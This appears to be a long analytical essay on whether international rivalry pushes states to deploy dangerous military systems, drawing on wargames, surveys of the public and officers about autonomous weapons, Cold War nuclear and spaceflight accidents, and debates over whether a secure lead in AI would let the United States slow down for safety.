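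Players also acted on motives that had little to do with the foreign rival. American companies often agreed to build autonomous weapons for their government in return for resources or favourable policies. American teams spent many of their turns on elections, and a change of president from Democrat to Republican usually damaged trust and existing agreements. This fits Jervis's worry that leaders cannot bind their successors, although the players' own views of Republicans may have contributed.

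The facilitators found the Chinese team at least as careful about safety as the American one. But most of the players were American or European, so this is mainly evidence of how they imagine the Chinese government.

The games are weak evidence about real states. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ruled on the players' moves and then wrote the paper. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory. They also built the game to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, and they left out games from 2023 onwards that used a new set of policy options. Above all, every game put the players in a race. The games help to show how an agreement might collapse, but how often this happens depends heavily on rules the designers chose.

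### What people say when a rival has the weapon

Surveys can mention a rival to some people and not to others, which neither the race experiment nor the games did. In an early example, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) described autonomous weapons differently to different respondents. He found that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, for instance because they protected American troops. Competition from other countries could also raise support.

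The political scientist Charli Carpenter criticised this work in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Her own 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons. She objected, among other things, that the experiment tested only scenarios favourable to the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). He accepted that a scenario with a clearly inferior weapon would probably have increased opposition, but he had wanted to see whether the opposition Carpenter found could soften, and it did. His respondents were a convenience sample, so they may not have represented the country.

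In a 2018 survey of American internet users by Brookings, a Washington think tank, support for developing AI technologies for warfare rose from 30% to 45% when respondents were asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing such weapons. Opposition fell from 39% to 25%. Both questions appear to come from the same survey, so some respondents may have changed their answers because they thought they were expected to. The pattern has lasted. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which Americans opposed developing AI weapons by 48% to 39%, but not when the question supposed that another country was working on them.

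A newer experiment with 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?*, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons also rose when people learned that others, whether rivals or allies, were already developing them. Fear of attack doesn't easily explain why an ally's weapon would have this effect. Some respondents may have reasoned that the weapon can't be so bad if a friendly democracy is building it, or may just not have wanted their own country to be left out. If so, ending hostility with China would remove only part of the pressure to develop these weapons.

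The rivalry argument also assumes that people will accept a less reliable weapon because a rival has one. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, support for autonomous weapons depended strongly on how error-prone people believed them to be. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* tested people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China and found that support changed with the risk of hitting the wrong target, but not with whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. A survey could test the assumption directly by varying both the weapon's error rate and whether a rival already has it, then checking whether people tolerate more errors when the rival does.

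### What officers trust

Officers are closer to the decision than the public is. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many of the American military's future generals and admirals study. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The details varied at random, including how precise the technology was, how many civilians died and which other country had adopted it.

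Officers did not trust the AI more if China or Russia also used it, although Lushenko had expected them to. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust stayed at about 0.65 whichever country had adopted it. Other details mattered much more. The highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a mixture of human and machine control. The highest level of precision raised it by 0.11, and international regulation by 0.09.

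The result supports Horowitz's view that armed forces want their systems to work, and it is somewhat reassuring that a rival's progress didn't increase officers' trust in the technology. But trust here means expecting the technology to perform reliably, and a rival's purchase is weak evidence of reliability. One officer pointed out that China might have developed countermeasures to a technology it used itself. Rivalry is worrying because it could lead officers to field a system they *don't* trust, and the survey didn't ask whether they would. Every scenario was also set in a war against a strong enemy and named another country that had the technology, so, as in the £2 race, there was no condition without competition.

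### From surveys to governments

Most of the surveys also ask about developing weapons, which is a much smaller step than deploying them. In a poll for ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, only 21% of Americans supported both developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China. In every country, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI. People may support a research programme at home because a rival has one, but that may not lead them to support a weapon that chooses its own targets.

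Jungherr and colleagues also found that Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. More surprisingly, so were people who saw AI as risky. The researchers suggest that some respondents regard dangerous technology as a strategic necessity, which is close to the reasoning in Hegseth's January memo. But these are correlations, and people who distrust Russia may favour all military spending.

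Public opinion can permit a deployment or make it politically difficult, but it seldom determines when the deployment happens. Officials also consider intelligence reports, budgets and their own careers, and they can shape what the public believes. Horowitz argues that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so the way leaders present them has a large influence. The 15-point rise in the 2018 survey may therefore be a better measure of how much support a government could gain by mentioning a rival, whether or not the rival was its real reason, than of how the government would react to one.

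However, talk of a rival does not seem to turn people against arms control. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, competition from other countries made Americans more willing to build the weapons but had no effect on their support for global cooperation to limit them. A president who had warned voters about Chinese AI for years could probably still win their support for a treaty.

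## Nuclear and space programmes with and without a strong rival

The United States and the Soviet Union ran nuclear forces and space programmes through decades of intense rivalry, and the programmes continued after the rivalry faded around 1990. Historians can therefore compare the same organisations, often with the same equipment, under strong and weak competition. None of these cases involves AI, but the machines were dangerous and hard to control, and official inquiries often established who was in a hurry and why.

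### Bombers on alert

In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers, feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground. It planned to keep a third of them loaded and ready to take off within 15 minutes. General Thomas Power, who took command in July 1957, started this ground alert on 1 October. SAC acknowledged in its official history (Strategic Air Command, 1991) that he did so before testing was complete and with many administrative details unresolved. One of the three trials continued into November.

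Power also wanted some bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air at all times. He told Congress why in 1959: "We must impress Mr. Khrushchev that we have it." The flights became known as Chrome Dome, and their main phase ran from 1961 to 1968.

Crews usually kept the capsule of nuclear material for early bombs apart from the explosives. The newer "sealed-pit" bombs on these flights held the two together permanently, which saved time in an emergency but meant that a fire or crash could scatter plutonium.

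Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) lists five crashes. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, and a single switch in the "safe" position prevented it from exploding, according to laboratory reports published by the National Security Archive (2022). On 17 January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and spread plutonium over the countryside, and the US Navy took 11 weeks to recover the bomb that fell in the sea. On 21 January 1968 smoke from seat cushions too close to a heat source forced a B-52 crew to bail out near Thule in Greenland, and all four of the plane's bombs broke up on the ice.

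SAC's historians wrote that alert operations went "without incident" until Palomares, which ignores the first three crashes on the magazine's list.

The magazine's figures allow a rough estimate of how often the bombers crashed. If four to 12 of them were in the air at any time, each on a 24-hour mission, SAC flew roughly 10,000 to 31,000 missions from January 1961 to January 1968. That is one crash for every 2,000 to 6,000 missions. Any single flight was unlikely to crash, but SAC flew so many that at least one crash was almost certain.

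The bomber flights ended the day after the Thule crash, two decades before the end of the Cold War. Senior Pentagon officials had been trying to stop them for several years, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), and the crash gave them the opportunity. SAC's historians add that the accidents alone would not have ended the flights. The flights had also become too expensive, and missiles in hardened silos could now survive a surprise attack at much lower cost. The Soviet Union was still a rival, but the United States no longer expected to lose its ability to retaliate if the bombers stayed on the ground. So the pressure created by competition can fall while the competition continues, if somebody finds a safer way to meet the same threat.

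The Soviet Union was in the same rivalry but, unlike the United States, did not routinely keep armed bombers on alert, in the air or on the ground (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). India and Pakistan have fought several wars with each other, but in 2016 both stored their warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft.

Blair (2014) recounts that American presidents had allowed generals to launch nuclear weapons on their own authority under certain conditions, but Soviet leaders refused to do so because it went against their habit of central control. Soviet leaders did, however, build a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation, and they followed the United States into launch-on-warning, a policy of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. Rivalry pushed both states towards faster systems, but their political habits influenced which precautions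 they gave up.

### The missile gap

Part of the threat that the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) was responding to did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American analysts expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. Soon after taking office, he ordered SAC to put half its bombers on ground alert, and it reached that level in July 1961. In September, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missiles, though the true number was probably about four.

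After the discovery, the United States kept bombers on alert and went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy had other reasons for alarm, including the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In 1968 SAC still had to keep about 40% of its bombers and nearly all its missiles ready. The Soviet Union also built hundreds of missiles later in the decade, partly to close the real gap, which was in America's favour.

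The missile gap is good evidence that a state will deploy more when it exaggerates a threat. The United States had also exaggerated a threat when it began the Manhattan Project for fear of a German bomb. The missile gap also suggests that better intelligence about China may not be enough to slow the Pentagon down, because by the time analysts corrected their mistake about Soviet missiles, the crews were trained and the alert had become normal.

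### Soviet haste and the Moon race

Soviet leaders knew how far behind the United States they were. In October 1960 a prototype of their new R-16 missile sprang a fuel leak on the launch pad at Baikonur. The safe course was to drain the missile before repairing it, but that would have caused a long delay. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, had the crews repair it with its tanks full and sat close by to hurry them along. On 24 October the second stage ignited and killed Nedelin and dozens of others, perhaps more than 100. The Soviet Union wanted the R-16 because of the United States, but historians usually connect the rush with 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution.

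The submarine K-19 is a clearer case of a navy trying to catch up. The first American submarine with nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the Soviet navy rushed K-19 into service in response. On 4 July 1961, while K-19 was in the North Atlantic, the cooling system of one of its reactors failed. There was no backup system, so crewmen went into the reactor compartment to improvise one. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

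Kennedy promised in 1961 to put a man on the Moon before the decade was out. NASA then had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained flammable materials, and its hatch opened inwards. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it. The deadline created haste, but NASA had also used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft, so the practice was not a shortcut introduced in 1967 to beat the Soviet Union.

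Three months later, Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1's parachutes failed. All three earlier attempts at an uncrewed Soyuz flight had gone badly wrong, and the obvious precaution was another uncrewed test. But the Soviet Union had not put anyone in space for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. By most accounts, Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular flight, preferably around May Day.

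Of these accidents, Soyuz 1 and K-19 best fit the argument about rivalry, because in both a state that was falling behind put people into a machine that was not ready. But Soviet holidays also seem to have influenced the timing of Soyuz 1 and the R-16 test, and an agreement with the United States would not have removed that pressure.

### Safety and deployment as the Cold War ended

*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by three physicists for the House Armed Services Committee, concluded that American nuclear weapons programmes during the Cold War had given military requirements, such as the greatest explosive power for a given weight, priority over safety. In 1983, for example, the designers of the warhead for the Trident II submarine missile decided not to use "insensitive" explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash. The missile also carried its warheads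 close to a rocket stage whose fuel could detonate. The physicists also complained that officials had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade.

In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote that seven weapons carried by aircraft had to be retired or refitted because of safety problems. The government responded with "mostly delaying actions", according to the National Security Archive. A 1986 Sandia study in the Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) conceded that the United States could not claim to take every possible action to keep combat-ready weapons safe.

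In 1990, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney permanently banned loading one suspect missile onto alert bombers in peacetime. By 1995, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the government had resolved most of the panel's concerns, partly by retiring older weapons.

The timing suggests that easing the rivalry made it easier to prioritise safety. The panel argued that the new strategic situation was an opportunity to change the balance. But Senator John Glenn had also taken an interest, Sandia's directors had testified before Congress and the *Washington Post* had published the story. These pressures together might have improved safety in 1980 as well.

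The case is stronger for the changes that President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991. He said a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was "no longer a realistic threat" and immediately took the bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States was already due to give up under a new treaty. By the next afternoon, no American bomber was on alert for the first time in 34 years. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the order covered 280 bombers, but according to SAC, only about 40 were on alert on a typical day. So the alert had already shrunk a great deal since 1961, when it covered half of a much larger force.

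Both sides also withdrew short-range nuclear weapons, perhaps 17,000 of them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* reports that the United States destroyed about 2,100 artillery shells and short-range missiles. The US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, which Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the largest cut in so short a time.

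These reductions are the best evidence from the history of either programme that dangerous deployments fall when a rivalry weakens. The American president gave the reduced threat as his reason for ordering them, and he acted within weeks of a failed coup in Moscow. But the Soviet side also had another motive. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, report that Moscow was very worried about keeping control of its weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as the Soviet Union broke up. A government that fears losing its weapons may bring them home even if its rival is as threatening as ever.

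In late 1989 General John Chain, then head of the US Strategic Air Command, proposed to stop flying an airborne command post around the clock, largely to save money. Defence leaders refused because they thought it would send the Soviets the wrong signal. They accepted the proposal within a year, by which time they were less afraid of an attack, had more confidence in their warning systems and faced more pressure on the budget.

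After the stand-down, SAC still kept 500 intercontinental missiles on alert, the posture most likely to start a war by mistake. In January 1995, when relations with Washington were unusually good, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear launch. Twenty years later, the United States and Russia still kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. The weaker rivalry had led the two countries to take thousands of weapons out of service, but they could still launch some of the others as quickly as before.

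### Minot and the Kursk

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles, and crews should have removed the warheads first. Someone had changed the plan to include a different set of missiles, but the crews' daily paperwork still listed the original set, which nobody had prepared.

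Four groups should have noticed that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes how the crew that opened the storage building failed to check the missiles properly, and how the towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew then skipped their own checks. The initial check should have taken about 45 minutes and been finished before any other work began, but crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer during the check. Minot had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 it was using a sheet of paper. The towing crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

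Nobody had ordered these shortcuts to keep up with a rival. The Defense Science Board found a marked decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War and listed eight changes that had contributed, starting with the disappearance of the Soviet Union. The others included smaller nuclear forces, cuts to headquarters staff and the demands of other wars. *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, listed arms control treaties and the lower level of alert among the reasons the Air Force had given nuclear weapons less attention and money. It also found that the service had cut nuclear training and education almost to nothing.

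The people who reached these conclusions had some stake in them. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had asked the task force to reinforce international confidence in the American deterrent as well as to look into safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticises the task force for moving from investigating an accident to promoting nuclear weapons. An officer who wants a larger nuclear budget also has a reason to blame neglect. Still, the skipped checks are documented, and outside panels had been warning about declining attention since the 1990s.

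The Air Force responded to the Minot incident, and a review three and a half years later found progress but also serious remaining problems, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*. The review recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, so the Air Force may have overcorrected.

The 2007 Minot flight caused a scandal because it was unauthorised. In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command deliberately flew at least 1,400 missions a year with hydrogen bombs on board. Crews may well have taken less care over each weapon in 2007 than in 1967, but the danger to people living under the flight paths had fallen by much more. However, the Minot missiles sat unguarded for hours, so neglect also created a risk of theft, which is largely separate from the risk of a crash.

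The Russian submarine Kursk sank on 12 August 2000, during the navy's largest exercise in years. Hydrogen peroxide leaked from a practice torpedo and exploded, and about two minutes later the fire set off other torpedoes. All 118 men aboard died. Britain had given up peroxide torpedoes after one exploded in HMS *Sidon* in 1955. The official Russian inquiry found breaches of discipline and badly maintained equipment. Russian rescuers could not open the escape hatch, and Norwegian divers opened it nine days after the sinking.

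The Soviet navy sent K-19 to sea without a backup system because it was in a hurry. The Kursk belonged to a navy that could no longer afford to maintain its submarines properly, but the old rivalry still had some effect in 2000. On an earlier voyage, the Kursk's crew had disabled its emergency buoy, reportedly so that it could not float up by accident and reveal the submarine to the American navy.

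### The space shuttle

NASA had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon in 1969, but it was still in a hurry in the 1980s. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of its boosters had failed on a cold morning. Engineers at the company that built the booster had argued against the launch, and NASA had in effect asked them to prove that launching was unsafe.

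The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the haste in the shuttle programme to NASA's own promises. The agency had said that the shuttle would make spaceflight "routine and economical", which required many flights, and in 1985 it was planning for 24 a year by 1990. The nine flights of 1985 had already strained the agency. Spare parts were scarce, astronauts were getting less time to train, and some staff at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. NASA also had launch dates to keep for paying customers. The pressure to launch came mostly from customers and budgets, although the United States still had a Cold War rival.

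The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, 11 years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and again seven people died. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch and made a hole in its heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident partly to the end of the Cold War. Competition with the Soviet Union had been the main political reason for sending Americans into space, and without it NASA could not get larger budgets. Over a decade the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power, while NASA cut staff, handed some safety oversight to contractors and delayed safety upgrades.

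NASA did not cut the number of shuttle flights to match its shrinking budget. The shuttle flew about five times a year before Challenger and about six times a year between its return in 1988 and the loss of Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shrinking budget had strongly shaped the conditions in which managers worked. Managers were also under intense pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date that the board called artificial.

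NASA's budget after the Cold War can't fully explain the shuttle's safety problems, because foam had been hitting shuttles since the early 1980s and NASA had come to accept it before the Cold War ended. No crew died on a Soyuz between 1971 and the shuttle's retirement in 2011, even though the Russian space programme was desperately short of money in the 1990s. Neglect after a rivalry ends is a danger, but a simple, well-proven machine seems to remain safer under it than a complicated one.

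### What accident counts can show

Inquiries are held after failures, so comparing them leaves out the times when haste worked. In December 1968 NASA sent three men around the Moon in Apollo 8, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would get there first. Their Saturn V rocket had flown only twice before, and the second flight had gone badly. If the crew had died, Apollo 8 would be a standard example of reckless competition. Measuring how much haste added to the risk would require a list of all the launches, both hurried and unhurried.

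An accident also differs from a decision to deploy. The R-16 explosion and the Apollo 1 fire happened during tests, so neither counts as deployment. A state can make a terrible decision and still avoid disaster for years, as the United States mostly did with Chrome Dome.

Rates are better than anecdotes, although few programmes have kept suitable records. The shuttle and the American submarine fleet come closest.

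| Programme | Period | Flights or years | Spacecraft or submarines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | 1981–86 | 25 flights | 1 |
| Space shuttle | 1988–2003 | 88 flights | 1 |
| Space shuttle | 2005–11 | 22 flights | 0 |
| US submarines (losses outside combat) | 1915–63 | 48 years | 16 |
| US submarines (losses outside combat) | 1964–2003 | 40 years | 1 |

The shuttle's loss rate was lower in the period that ended with Columbia than in the one that ended with Challenger, even though the budget had shrunk. But two accidents are too few to prove that the risk changed. If it had been the same on all 113 flights up to Columbia, there would have been about a 40% chance that at least one of the two losses fell among the first 25. The technology also matured. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts retrospectively estimated the risk of losing a crew at roughly one in ten on the early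 flights and one in 90 on the last ones. Improvements from 30 years of learning could have hidden any harm that the budget cuts did.

The US Navy's submarine losses are evidence against a simple link between rivalry and carelessness. In April 1963 the USS *Thresher* sank with 129 men, and the Navy responded with the SUBSAFE programme, which certifies the parts that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface. The Navy has lost only one submarine since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been fully certified. Most of that improvement came during the Cold War, when the fleet's main job was to hunt Soviet submarines or hide from them.

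*The Perils of Chrome Dome* counts 25 accidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between February 1950 and January 1968. Five of them happened in 1958, when tension after Sputnik had increased the pace of operations. Rivalry may explain that cluster, but it could also be chance. If 25 accidents fell at random over 18 years, there would be about a one-in-five chance of some year having at least five.

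The physicists who reported to the House Armed Services Committee found that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since the airborne alert ended in 1968. Other accidents still happened. In 1980 a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas, killing an airman and throwing out the warhead, which stayed intact. The rivalry was still strong in the tense early 1980s, but the United States avoided another accident like the one at Palomares, mainly because it had ended the dangerous practice of flying bombers with hydrogen bombs aboard.

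### Fewer deployments and less care

A weaker rivalry can reduce both the number of dangerous systems in use and the care each one gets. The expected number of accidents is the number of uses multiplied by the chance that each use goes wrong. For example, a force that flies 100 risky missions a year, each with a 1% chance of an accident, should expect one accident a year. If the rivalry eases and the force flies 40 missions, but neglect doubles the risk of each, it should expect 0.8 accidents a year, only a small improvement. If it still flies all 100 missions at the doubled risk, it should expect two.

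The bombers were like the force that flew less, except that they stopped flying with nuclear weapons altogether. That is why attention to the remaining weapons could decline for 16 years after 1991 without leading to anything worse than the 2007 Minot incident. NASA after the Cold War was more like the force that kept flying, because it lost the money the rivalry had brought but kept the schedule.

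If competition in military AI eased, a defence ministry would face the same choice about the systems it already had in service. Its testing budget would be easy to cut, since officials could no longer cite a rival to justify it. The ministry could probably manage with fewer testers if it retired its riskiest systems first. If it cut testers while keeping every system in use, it would repeat NASA's mistake and could end up with more poorly controlled AI than it had during the race.

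## Whether a secure lead lets a state slow down

A state with a secure lead can slow down without a treaty or inspectors, even if every other state keeps racing. An agreement restrains only the states that keep it, so an honest state may fall behind one that cheats. Anyone who doubts that China would keep a promise about AI therefore has a good reason to prefer a lead to an agreement.

### The argument for winning first

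Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a secure lead would let a state slow down in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to take over AI research and then improve extremely fast, in an "intelligence explosion". During it, he argues, the leading country might have to pause for six months to check that its systems were safe, or move much of its computing power into alignment research. The United States would have no time for either if it led China by two months, but with a two-year lead it could use some of that time for safety.

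Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because states would gain too much by cheating. He argues that Cold War arms control was stable because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have disarmed the other by secretly building more. The temptation to cheat would be much greater if a few months' progress in AI could decide who dominates the world. He therefore wants the United States to get ahead first and negotiate afterwards. Once China knew it had lost, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept rules on safety.

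The same reasoning applies to ordinary military AI. A defence ministry that knows its rival's air-defence system is five years away can run trials for another year without losing its lead.

How secure the lead has to be depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of losing control. Suppose the leading state has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI if it goes ahead now, and pausing for safety work would cut that to 4%. If the state thinks being overtaken is as bad as losing control, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken in the meantime is below about 6%.

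### What the United States does with its lead

American officials also want a lead, but they seldom talk about using it to slow down. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (2026), a summary of a student debate at Harvard, lists four documents that define the current policy, including Hegseth's January memo. Their shared aim is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", largely by removing rules and speeding up development. The students who defended the policy argued that falling behind is the greatest danger, so it is better to act on an imperfect strategy now than to wait for a perfect one.

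Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has defended the lead on several grounds. In May 2026 he said it was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). By September he was warning that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On 20 November, just back from the Shenzhen summit, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

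President Trump has drawn almost the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead so that the United States could take precautions. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The administration could still be planning to use its lead to take precautions at a more dangerous moment, but it has not said how large a lead it would need first. Rendall and colleagues similarly object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime once it had won.

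Export controls are one way to keep the lead. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can get around the ban by renting the chips in other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

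Chip controls have an advantage over a crash programme because they widen the lead by slowing the rival, so the leader doesn't have to cut its own testing. But they also give the rival more reason to build its own chips. Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may legally buy because it was developing its own, which were "probably many years behind". The controls may be working, or China may be learning to do without American chips, in which case the controls will matter less each year.

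Bessent also said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", which PBS News took to mean that no more were needed (*Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). A week earlier he had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of shipping Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it did. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Trump wanted China to get nothing better than the H100, which is a weaker chip than the H200. If a cabinet secretary can give two versions of the limit in a week, outsiders will struggle to tell how big a lead the controls are meant to preserve.

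If Chinese chips really are many years behind, the United States can probably do more testing than Hegseth's 30-day target allows without falling behind. But a lead in chips doesn't guarantee a lead in models or weapons.

### Why trying to get ahead can backfire

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence could overpower all the others. They point out that a rival who believed this would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished.

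They see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race too close for the leader to slow down for safety. Theft creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. The state that is behind might also gamble on less careful development, as some formal models predict.

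Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a laggard would attack. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a state could see that its rival's AI was in an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to pause at that point, so the pause might come when its rival is most frightened.

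Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. By the formula for the ministry's choice, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance (11%) that its rival will do the same. But a government that shares Bessent's view of a Chinese victory would rate holding back alone far lower than 0. A rating of −20 would raise the threshold to 72%. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that cooperation is achievable therefore depends on governments fearing the race itself about as much as losing it.

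*Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) adds that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous race more likely. This claim is hard to test, though Scharre has much the same worry about talk of an arms race.

These objections are most convincing when a lead would be decisive. If the United States were two years ahead in drone software, China would dislike but could survive it, and would have little reason to start a war. A lead in ordinary military AI may therefore be safer to hold, and easier to use for testing, than the lead in superintelligence that Aschenbrenner wants.

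### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

By the end of 1944 the United States had good evidence that Germany, its main competitor for an atomic bomb, had dropped out. The United States was then about as far ahead as a state could hope to be, but it did not slow down.

In 1942 Germany considered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb and decided against it. According to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and making other weapons required the same workers and raw materials. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted firmer proof.

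A mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to look for a German atomic bomb program. In Strasbourg in late 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, was fully satisfied only in April 1945, when Allied troops seized most of Germany's uranium. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer how wonderful it was that they would not have to use their own bomb, and the officer replying that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

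Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, is the only scientist known to have left the atomic bomb project on grounds of conscience. He had joined only because he feared a German bomb, and he left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in December 1944. Forty years later he wrote that Groves had shocked him in March 1944 by remarking that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

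Rotblat asked others why they had stayed, and the reasons they gave did not depend on competition from Germany. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

Other scientists raised doubts but stayed on the project. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck recommended demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land before using it on a city. In July Leo Szilárd, who had helped to start the project, collected 70 signatures for a petition asking President Truman to decide personally and to use the bomb only if Japan had first refused to surrender. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

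J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff never worked harder to speed up the project than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan. Historians offer several explanations for the hurry.

The war with Japan best explains the bomb's use. The project's military committee discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target in May 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Japan was therefore already a possible target before Germany surrendered. Japan had no serious nuclear programme, so the pressure came from fighting a war rather than from racing a competitor.

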